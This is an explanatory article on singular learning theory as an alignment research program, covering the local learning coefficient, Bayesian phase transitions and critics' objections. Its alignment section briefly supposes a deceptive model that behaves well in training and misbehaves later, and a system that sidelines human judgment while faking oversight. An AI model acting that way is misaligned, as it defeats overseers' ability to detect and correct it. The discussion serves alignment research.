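# Singular learning theory as an AI alignment research program, and its critics

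## Loss landscapes, Bayesian posteriors and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with his students and collaborators for more than two decades. Since 2023 a group of researchers, first at Timaeus and since 2026 at Resolution, has argued that the theory can show how training data shapes what a network computes, and so help to align AI systems. Critics doubt this, and much of the dispute concerns the local learning coefficient, a number that measures how much room the parameters of a trained network have to move before its performance suffers.

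Alignment here has a fairly narrow meaning: an AI system is aligned if it tries to carry out a person's wishes. This definition comes from *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which sets aside the question of whose wishes should count. A system can be aligned in this sense and still fail through incompetence. It can also pass all its developers' tests and be misaligned, because two networks can do equally well on the training data, compute their answers differently, and behave differently on inputs that the training data did not cover.

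### Parameters and loss

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, also called weights. The symbol w denotes the whole list of parameters, and d denotes its length. Given an input x, the network assigns a probability to each possible output y. The loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct output. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and about 0.11 if it is 0.9. The average loss over the n training examples is the training loss Lₙ(w). The average over the distribution that the data come from is the population loss L(w). Nobody can compute the population loss exactly, but most of the theory is about its shape.

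The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each point w in d-dimensional space is the loss at w. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, starts from a random point and takes many small steps downhill, estimating the slope at each step from a small batch of examples.

Networks at different points in the loss landscape can compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of much of the work on SLT and deep learning, calls symmetries like this one "boring" in an interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. They exist nearly everywhere in the landscape, so they do little to distinguish one solution from another.

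The amount of redundancy in a network's weights can vary across parameter space. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes f(x) = u·v·x, and the correct output is always zero. Any setting with u = 0 or v = 0 is then perfect, so the perfect settings form a cross. Away from the center of the cross, only one of the weights can change without making the output wrong. At the center, either weight can change alone, but changing both makes the output wrong. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) study this variation in ReLU networks in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*.

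Degeneracy is the freedom to move a model's parameters with little or no change in loss. Statisticians call a model regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures to second order how much the predictions change in each parameter direction, has no flat directions. A model that fails either condition is singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that ordinary feedforward ReLU networks are singular because the matrix has flat directions at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

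Watanabe (2024) argues in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that singularity matters for alignment because inspecting a singular model's parameters cannot settle whether the model learned what its designer intended. The parameters have no fixed roles, whereas in a classical model each parameter has a definite role and an engineer can inspect its value to see why the model gave an answer.

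### The posterior, and sampling from it

Bayesian inference does not pick one setting of the parameters. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over all settings, and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·Lₙ(w))

Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss matter greatly with a large dataset. If the prior gives two settings equal weight, then with 1,000 examples the one whose average loss is 0.01 lower gets about 22,000 times the posterior weight of the other.

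Research on neural networks commonly uses two modified posteriors. A tempered posterior multiplies the exponent by an inverse temperature β, giving exp(−n·β·Lₙ(w)). At β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Smaller values flatten it, and as β grows without limit it concentrates on the best-fitting settings. A local posterior is restricted to the neighborhood of one trained network w₀. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) does this softly, with a further factor exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²) that penalizes distance from w₀, so a larger γ keeps the distribution closer to w₀. For theory, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses an "annealed" variant that replaces the training loss with the population loss.

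Sampling from a posterior means drawing parameter settings at random, with each region of parameter space drawn in proportion to its posterior probability. For a local posterior, each draw is a slightly altered copy of the trained network. To estimate the posterior average of some quantity, such as the loss on a benchmark, researchers measure it on many draws and take the mean. Exact sampling is infeasible for a large network, so they commonly approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD step moves the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back a little toward w₀, and adds random noise. One step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

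### The local learning coefficient

Stand at a minimum w₀ of the population loss, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the height above it. Choose a tolerance ε and ask how much of the nearby parameter space has K below ε. Call that volume V(ε). It shrinks to nothing as ε goes to zero, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, says how fast. In the definition that Lau and colleagues adapted from Watanabe's, for small ε

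V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The coefficient is always a positive rational number, a fact that rests on a deep theorem in algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities.

With one parameter w and K = w², the condition K < ε means that w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴, the interval has length 2·ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second function is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of w satisfies K < ε when ε is small.

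With two parameters and K = (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves K unchanged, so the good settings form a strip along a line. Reducing ε narrows the strip in proportion to ε^(1/2) but doesn't shorten it. Hence λ = 1/2, the same as for K = w², although the model has twice as many parameters. The values match because, in the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v, K equals s² and doesn't depend on t. Lau and colleagues prove that λ never changes under a smooth, invertible change of variables like this one, whereas the volume V(ε) generally does.

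The table gives volumes inside the box where every parameter runs from −1 to 1.

| K | Parameters | V at ε = 0.01 | V at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| u²·v² | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2, with m = 2 |

The fourth row is the regular case with two parameters. With d parameters and a loss that curves upward in every direction, the good region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Every minimum of a regular model has this same λ, so λ can't distinguish one minimum from another. In a singular model, λ can be less than d/2 and depends on the minimum and the data.

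The last row is the cross from the u·v·x network, measured at its center. Its volume falls by a factor of 5.9 between the two columns, whereas ε^(1/2) alone would give 10. Fitting a plain power law to those two volumes would give an exponent of about 0.39 instead of 0.5. The gap comes from the logarithm and closes only slowly as ε shrinks. Because λ describes a limit, measurements at a finite tolerance can differ from it.

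Curvature alone does not always determine the learning coefficient, λ. For a loss like K = (u + v)², λ is half the number of curved directions. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, give two functions for which this method fails, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²·w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, so no measure based on the matrix of second derivatives can distinguish them there. Yet λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. These values follow from two of Watanabe's rules for functions of separate variables: the coefficient of a sum is the sum of its terms' coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smallest of its factors' coefficients.

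The learning coefficient λ has two common interpretations. Murfet and colleagues treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters near a solution, though it need not be a whole number. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when halving an already small error. Under both interpretations, a low λ means the solution is simple and degenerate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same account in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, where they explain that a random nudge to the parameters is more likely to raise the loss around a solution with high λ.

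"Simple" here means simple for this particular model to implement, which can differ sharply from the everyday meaning. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter model that blends two functions, w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity sits at w = 1 and has λ = 1/2. The lookup table sits at w = 0, where the eighth power makes the loss landscape extremely flat, and has λ = 1/16, so it is the simpler of the two by this measure. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that parameters in real networks act more like source code than like a blending knob, but they offer this as an intuition, not a result.

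### The free energy expansion

The coefficient matters to a Bayesian because it determines how much posterior probability a region of the landscape collects. For a region around w₀, let Z be the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over it. The region's posterior probability is proportional to Z. The quantity −log Z, which statisticians call the free energy by analogy with physics, is therefore low where the probability is high. Watanabe's central theorem, in its local form, states that as n grows

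−log Z ≈ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n

with a correction of (m − 1)·log log n when the multiplicity exceeds 1, and otherwise terms that stay bounded.

The second term can be derived roughly as follows. With n examples, the exponential heavily cuts the weight of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than about 1/n. The remaining settings fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. This can be checked exactly for K = w², where the integral of exp(−n·w²) is √(π/n) and its negative logarithm is ½·log n plus a constant.

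The formula trades accuracy against complexity. The first term penalizes poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so it matters relatively less as the data grows. With 1,000 examples, a λ lower by 10 offsets a loss that is higher by 0.069 per example, but with a million examples it offsets only 0.00014. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with lower λ gets more of the posterior. The case for applying SLT to alignment starts from this tradeoff between simple and accurate solutions.

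For a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a textbook rule for choosing between models. The rule's penalty for a neural network with millions of parameters would be so large that it would almost never select the network. Murfet and colleagues point out that using the rule this way is a mathematical error, because the derivation of d/2 holds only for regular models. They add that if the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n, so a lower coefficient also means better generalization.

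### Bayesian theorems and networks trained by gradient descent

All these results about probability and prediction concern Bayesian inference with many samples, and Watanabe remarks that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. The results also require the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, which the kink in a ReLU unit can violate, and w₀ to be at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby. A further condition, relatively finite variance, bounds how much the log-likelihood may fluctuate from example to example. It holds whenever the model can reproduce the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

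The larger gap is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. Developers run SGD, which follows one path downhill and returns one setting of the parameters, not a distribution over all of them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the settings most probable under the posterior. Wang and Murfet cite some theoretical and empirical evidence for a correspondence between SGD and the posterior, but call it a hypothesis rather than a theorem. The meaning of n also changes, because in the theorems it counts distinct samples, while a training run may pass over one fixed dataset many times. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate the question of which solution the posterior favors from the question of when SGD moves from one solution to another.

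None of this affects the definition of λ, which refers only to volumes in the loss landscape and so applies to a network found by SGD as it does to any other. But there is no proof that a region's low λ makes SGD more likely to end up there.

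## The case for building alignment on singular learning theory

The researchers who want to build alignment on SLT accept that it is a theory of Bayesian inference and that developers train networks by other means. *You Are What You Eat*, by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, gives their reasons for using it anyway. The paper argues that aligning powerful AI systems requires understanding how training data shapes the computation inside a network. Most of the argument does not depend on SLT. The paper uses the theory to explain why training might produce a misaligned system even when the data specify the right behavior perfectly.

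### Alignment as a choice of data

Developers align a language model mainly by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on tasks paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people chose. In Constitutional AI, a model revises responses to fit a set of written principles, and the results become training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that all these methods change the data the network learns from, rather than writing goals or values into it directly.

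In *SLT for AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that developers align models in essentially the same way they make them more capable, except for the choice of data. Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, gives examples in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025). Training a model to predict the next word of internet text is ordinary pretraining, and the same procedure on examples of helpful behavior is fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker for mathematics produces a reasoning model, and with a reward learned from human preferences it is RLHF. When an audience member asked why data should matter more than architecture or computing power, Hoogland replied that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

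This premise covers most alignment methods. One exception is SteerRM, which reduces style bias in a reward model (the model that scores responses in RLHF) without any training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) compares SteerRM with its own data-based method.

### Equal loss, different computation

Several solutions often fit the same training data. Suppose a network has to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. It could learn the nesting rule, or it could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree on ")(", which has one of each but isn't properly nested. Wang and Murfet train networks on data where the rules never disagree, so either rule gets a perfect score on it.

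A tester who suspects that a network has learned the counting rule can expose it with a single string, but nobody can list in advance all the rules a language model might have learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore consider behavioral tests insufficient for a general system in wide use. They argue that networks generalize differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ, so researchers must study these as well as performance. They also cite work showing that further training can easily undo safety fine-tuning, which suggests to them that current methods create shallow structures.

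Deception is the hardest case. Hoogland describes a model that behaves just as an aligned model would during training but misbehaves later. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model passes them all. At a minimum, Hoogland wants interpretability research to tell such a model from an aligned one by its internal structure. A separate task, which Hoogland calls the science of alignment, is to work out which data would have produced the aligned model.

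If these premises are right, behavioral testing is not enough without some knowledge of a network's internals. It doesn't follow that this knowledge has to come from SLT, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also call for work in other mathematical and physical frameworks. They respond to critics who think that empirical methods will suffice or that the understanding the researchers want is out of reach.

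Their main argument that theory is needed comes from the history of steam engines. Engineers improved the engines by tinkering, then pushed them to pressures at which boilers exploded. In Hoogland's telling, an explosion at Norwich in 1817 killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also asked for research into the underlying laws, and thermodynamics followed some decades later. The story supports the claim that safety at extremes eventually needs theory, but it also shows that practical remedies came before the theory did.

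### Four kinds of structure

The proponents divide the path from data to behavior into four kinds of structure, and call the links among these the S4 correspondence. The table uses the definitions from Timaeus's February 2025 review of its work and adds the example of a language model learning to continue a phrase that has already occurred in the text.

| Structure | What it consists of | What determines it | Example |
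|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Statistical patterns in the training distribution | The choice of training data | Phrases recur, so an earlier occurrence helps to predict the next word |
| Loss landscape | The shape of the loss over parameter space, including its degeneracies | Data and architecture | Parameter settings that exploit recurrence have lower loss |
| Development | The path the optimizer follows during training | Loss landscape and optimizer | At some stage of training, the network begins to exploit recurrence |
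| Algorithm | The circuits in the trained network | Development | Some components find the earlier occurrence and others copy what came next |

Most of the support for this picture comes from small networks. Timaeus reports that small language models learn in distinct stages, which correspond to patterns such as common word pairs and recurring phrases, and that the LLC reveals boundaries between stages even where the loss does not. In the same review, Timaeus cautions that these results had not yet established whether the methods would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or make anyone safer.

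Hoogland hypothesizes that the geometry of the loss landscape around a trained network reflects the algorithm the network has learned, an idea called structural Bayesianism. Hoogland's example is a ReLU unit whose input is always negative. The unit always outputs zero, so the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing what the network computes. The landscape therefore has flat directions that reflect the fact that the algorithm doesn't use this unit. However, an interpreter has to infer the algorithm from the geometry, which the example doesn't show how to do, and different algorithms could produce similar flat directions.

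Proponents hope to at least partly reverse the chain from training data to learned algorithm, so that someone could start from the algorithm they want and work back to training data that produces it.

### A simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one

The central example in *You Are What You Eat* generously assumes that developers have written a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one coherent way of behaving. Aligned behavior is then the unique minimum of the population loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could still end at a different solution.

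Let v be the aligned solution. It has the lowest loss, but it needs accurate representations of many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, so its learning coefficient is high. Let u be a shortcut that complies on most training inputs. Its loss is slightly higher and its learning coefficient is lower. Write Δλ for λ(v) − λ(u) and Δloss for the loss at v minus the loss at u, so that Δλ is positive and Δloss is negative. Subtracting the free energy expansion for one region from that for the other gives

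log(posterior probability near u / posterior probability near v) ≈ Δλ · log n − |Δloss| · n

if the remaining terms cancel. The shortcut has more of the posterior as long as

n / log n < Δλ / |Δloss|

Take Δλ = 100 and a loss gap of 0.01. The right-hand side is 10,000, and the balance tips at n ≈ 117,000.

| Examples, n | For the shortcut, 100 · log n | For the aligned solution, 0.01 · n | Log-odds of the shortcut |
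|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 691 | 10 | +681 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 100 | +821 |
| 100,000 | 1,151 | 1,000 | +151 |
| 116,700 | 1,167 | 1,167 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 1,221 | 2,000 | −779 |

More data at first increases the shortcut's lead, which peaks at 10,000 examples. The odds later reverse abruptly, from about 460 to 1 for the shortcut at 116,000 examples to about 2,000 to 1 against it at 117,500. A jump of the posterior from one region to another at some critical amount of data is called a Bayesian phase transition.

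A dataset of 117,000 examples is small by modern standards, but the danger can persist in much larger datasets if the two solutions rarely disagree, because the loss gap can then be tiny. Suppose they differ on one training example in a million, where the shortcut's loss is higher by 1. The average gap is then 0.000001, and with the same Δλ the lower-loss solution becomes favored only at about 2.1 billion examples, of which about 2,100 distinguish the two. If developers raised the share of these distinguishing examples to one in a hundred, the gap would be 0.01 again and 117,000 examples would be enough. This is why using the theory to choose data is appealing, though the real calculation would be messier, because changing the data also changes the learning coefficients.

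If the gap is exactly zero, more data of the same kind only increases the simpler solution's advantage. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly throughout training would have this advantage if it were also the simpler solution.

The weakest point in the example is the assumption that misaligned solutions are simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report no measurements of λ for an aligned and a misaligned system. They call it reasonable to expect that a complex specification leaves room for shortcuts, and regard the theory as a proof of concept. The expectation is plausible, but human intuitions about which values are complicated are an uncertain guide to λ.

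They also worry that a network could learn some patterns in the data too well. One is that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Another is that people often make worse decisions than a highly capable AI would. A system that learned the second pattern might sideline human judgment while keeping up the appearance of oversight, a problem Murfet has called the "Queen's dilemma".

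### From sample size to training steps

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect the formula's n to training steps by hypothesizing that SGD at step t favors the solutions that the posterior favors at some sample size n, which grows with t. If so, training might favor the shortcut for some interval of steps before moving to the aligned solution. Nobody has derived the relation between n and t, so the 117,000 examples cannot be converted into a number of steps.

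The calculation also drops the smaller terms of the expansion. If these differed by 100 between the two solutions, the tipping point would move by about 11,000 examples. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes a fundamental tension between the expansion, which holds in the limit of large n, and a phase transition, which happens at a finite n.

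A further difficulty is that the posterior can jump between distant regions, whereas SGD has to move through the space between them. Chen and colleagues studied a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions, where its best solutions form regular polygons. The formula predicted that the posterior would shift from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling put the shift between 600 and 700. They never saw SGD make that transition. They conclude that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation, and hypothesize that the transitions that occur in SGD training have underlying Bayesian transitions. This is awkward for the alignment example, because the reassuring half of the story, in which training eventually leaves the shortcut for the aligned solution, needs the converse, that Bayesian transitions also occur in SGD training. Pepin Lehalleur and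 colleagues themselves allow that training might remain at the shortcut.

Their best evidence that SGD does follow the Bayesian pattern is Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, related by hidden coefficients, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The coefficients came from a fixed list of M possibilities. A network could memorize the list and work out which entries fit the data, or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients from the data and also works for ones not on the list. Memorizing is more accurate on the training distribution, but a longer list should make the memorizing solution more complex.

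With M between 16 and 128, the networks first moved toward ridge regression and later turned to memorizing. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where this two-stage path began to appear. The tradeoff between loss and complexity predicts both findings. With M at 362 or more, however, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there, although the Bayesian theory implies that they should eventually have left it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be too little training, limited capacity, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but they leave the question open. They attribute the overall pattern to an "as-yet-unknown principle" that resembles the Bayesian one.

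In this experiment, the simple solution generalized and the accurate one memorized. In the alignment example, the simple solution is the dangerous one. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm alignment, and developers would need to know which solution is simpler in each case.

The analogy is weaker still for reinforcement learning. The theory as described so far assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, but a system learning by reinforcement generates part of its own data through its actions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this as a further challenge and expect reinforcement learning to be a key part of training future models.

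### From detecting transitions to finding the knobs

The program's aims have changed considerably since it began. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it planned to focus on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. Its founders thought that phase transitions organize learning. They hoped to detect and understand these transitions well enough to build evaluation tools that would prevent dangerous capabilities and values from developing.

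They themselves raised the strongest criticism they knew of, which was that nobody could yet tell how common such transitions were or whether the transitions made a good target for alignment. In the discussion below the announcement, Murfet said he expected researchers to find large transitions first. He said the plan could fail if the transitions that matter for alignment were all so small that detecting them would take a great deal of computing power or far better methods.

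By February 2025, Timaeus described developmental interpretability as its original vision and organized its long-term work under the headings "Reading" and "Writing". Reading means inferring a network's algorithms from the geometry around its parameters. The tools for this have become finer, from the LLC of a whole network to refined LLCs for single components or kinds of data, and then to susceptibilities. Writing means choosing training data to produce the structure one wants, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call patterning. Timaeus was still interested in transitions, but a developer could in principle use these tools without finding any.

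Timaeus also took on more immediate problems. With the UK's AI Security Institute, it set out to determine whether a model's test scores came from memorization or from real generalization. It aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues first used patterning on a practical problem, in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They treat biases toward long or heavily formatted answers as a test, reasoning that developers who cannot direct such trivial behavior have little reason to expect to direct consequential behavior.

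Hoogland presented the most ambitious version of the program in a 2025 talk. Physicists can sometimes start from the optical or magnetic properties they want and derive a recipe for a material that has them. Hoogland hoped that developers might one day do the same for an AI system's values, capabilities and goals by designing how its data changes during training.

Resolution, which Timaeus researchers founded in 2026 with members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, expects less of SLT. In its founding announcement, it describes the theory as one bet in a portfolio, "all of which could fail", and says it does not aim for a complete understanding of deep learning. It says SLT "might give us the knobs", meaning when to intervene to influence a model's behavior most, but not the settings, meaning what that behavior should be. Resolution looks to scalable oversight for the settings.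 This is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided, such as having systems debate each other. The example in *You Are What You Eat* took the settings as given, since it assumed training data that already made aligned behavior the unique best solution.

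## Why skeptics doubt the program

The most detailed criticism of the program is about the free energy expansion, which the shortcut calculation depends on. The critics accept Watanabe's theorems but doubt that the theorems explain how real networks behave, or that researchers needed them to get the program's better results.

### Skalse's polynomial

A large network can fit its training data with many different functions, most of which would predict badly on new data, yet training tends to find one that predicts well. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT does not explain why. The functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting. Skalse objects that SLT abstracts away from both.

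His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

In Skalse's example, a learner sees one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit, and most people would guess the constant. To compute x⁴, the learner needs θ₁ = 1 and the other four coefficients equal to zero. This is easy because those coefficients are products of parameters. Setting one factor to zero makes a product zero, and the remaining factors can then take any value. To compute the constant 1, the learner needs five parameters that multiply to exactly 1, which leaves less freedom. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest λ. The learner therefore prefers the most complicated of the five functions, even though the learner meets all the theory's assumptions.

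Some details of Skalse's example need correcting. If the single data point is the whole data distribution, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because θ₁ can compensate for any change in the other parameters. A better comparison is how much of parameter space lies close to each function over a range of inputs. The error is then, up to constant factors, a sum of five squared coefficient errors, and λ is 5/2 for all five functions. They differ only in the multiplicity m, which still favors x⁴, but only through the logarithm. Skalse's claim about λ holds if each product is replaced by a power of one parameter, so that f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵.

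| Function | λ with products | m with products | λ with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.52 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 1.14 |

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet replied that λ measures simplicity only relative to a particular model. He then distinguished two questions about generalization. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, which Murfet thought SLT came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet conceded that SLT was far from answering the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

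Murfet did claim some progress on the harder part. Watanabe's theorems give the expected error on new data as roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from the theory. The question is then why neural networks have low values of all three on natural data. Murfet agreed that some introductory writing on SLT had led readers to think the matter was settled. He thought the theory's value at that time lay in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure.

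Other commenters thought the polynomial was too artificial. They argued that in a ReLU network, simpler functions leave the parameters more freedom. For example, if a network with four hidden units learns from data generated by a network with three, the spare unit can duplicate another unit or be switched off, so the solution is more degenerate than if fitting the data required all four. Skalse agreed that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But this fact about neural networks has to be added to SLT, and Skalse thinks that once it is added, SLT is no longer needed.

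Skalse's own explanation starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. He claims that random weights produce a function of complexity K with probability about 2^(−K), and that SGD resembles random sampling among the weights that fit the data. One commenter pointed out that the general argument for this bias toward simple functions gives only an upper limit on the probability of a complicated function. The limit holds for any simple parameter-function map, including polynomial fits that generalize poorly, so it does not explain why neural networks do better than other learners.

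Mathematicians have since filled in a little of what Murfet said was missing. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, studies the coefficients of deep networks with linear units and of three-layer ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends upper bounds to three-layer networks with other smooth activation functions. These networks are still much simpler than a modern language model. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the role of learning coefficients in networks with surplus parameters as poorly understood.

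Skalse is right that SLT does not explain why networks generalize well, but the alignment program depends on a different claim, that differences in λ between solutions of the same network affect which one training finds. The polynomial is still a problem for the program because, like the lookup table of Lau and colleagues, it shows that intuitions about which solution is simpler can get the order of the λs backwards, and the shortcut example relies on such intuitions.

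### Approximate singularities in high dimensions

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, objects to the use of the large-n limit, where n is the number of training examples. He likes SLT as a model of Bayesian learning and has co-written a paper on estimates of λ in networks that learn modular addition. He agrees that the expansion becomes exact for any fixed network as n grows. But networks have enormous numbers of parameters, and at a realistic n the error can be exponentially large in roughly that number. In the worst case, guaranteeing the prediction would take exponentially many examples. He therefore calls the argument that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

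The limit also requires the degeneracy to be exact. The function K = w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Add 0.001·w² and λ jumps to 1/2, the value for an ordinary quadratic bowl, and it would do so however small the added term was. The volume of good parameters changes much more gradually:

| Tolerance ε | Matching number of examples, about 1/ε | Exponent at which the volume is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.25 |
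| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.36 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million | 0.495 |

A learner with 10,000 examples behaves almost as if λ were 1/4, and the true value of 1/2 describes it well only from about 100 million examples. In this case a researcher could use 1/4 for small datasets and 1/2 for large ones. But a real network has a vast number of directions in parameter space, and the effective exponent may change at a different dataset size for each, so there may be no range of dataset sizes in which a single exponent fits.

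Vaintrob thinks this happens in practice and gives two examples. One is a network that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Such networks often memorize the training examples and generalize only much later, a delay called grokking. Vaintrob cites an analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect. The analysis predicts, and experiments confirm, that each neuron's input weights look like an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The network's answers are approximately right because the errors of many neurons average out. To first order, the free energy is then proportional to the number of neurons, with a constant of proportionality that comes from a numerical integral and is not rational. SLT requires λ to be rational, so Vaintrob concludes that no single singularity controls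 the free energy here. Cullen and colleagues have since proposed an account of grokking within SLT.

His other example is a matrix of weights that the learner has to write as a product of two thinner matrices, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. SLT gives an exact asymptotic formula if the small singular values are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In trained networks, the singular values shrink gradually, with the i-th proportional to roughly i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% below the 100th, so there is no natural cutoff. Vaintrob reports that setting the small values to zero gives the wrong power law for the free energy. He does not publish the full calculation, and he allows that factoring a matrix may be a poor model of learning in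 general.

Skalse had already questioned a related claim, that the posterior gathers around the points where valleys of low loss cross. In the loss x²·y², the valleys form a cross, as in the u·v·x network. Within the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, a central square a tenth as wide holds about 42% of the parameters with loss below 10⁻⁶ and about 69% of those with loss below 10⁻¹². Skalse's alternative loss, min(|x|, |y|), has the same cross at its minimum but is kinked, as the loss of a ReLU network can be. With this loss, the central square holds 10% of the low-loss parameters, and lowering the threshold does not raise that share.

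Murfet responds to worries about the limit by saying that experiments have to decide how well it works. He told Skalse that the formula had done surprisingly well at low n, and cited the polygon experiment by Chen and colleagues. The network in that experiment has 18 parameters, so its success does little to answer Vaintrob's objection, which is about high dimensions. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic. The dispute can be avoided by dropping the limit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of good parameters at a range of tolerances instead of extracting one exponent.

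Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work, including the measurements of susceptibilities. He argues that these results rely on standard links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning, and would hold even where the expansion around a singularity fails. Wang and Murfet say SLT is needed for two things, λ, which determines which of several equally good solutions the posterior favors, and the framework of posteriors and free energies in which they define susceptibilities. Vaintrob's objection applies only to the first. Researchers can estimate a susceptibility, which is a posterior average, without knowing whether the expansion holds, whereas the shortcut calculation uses the expansion directly.

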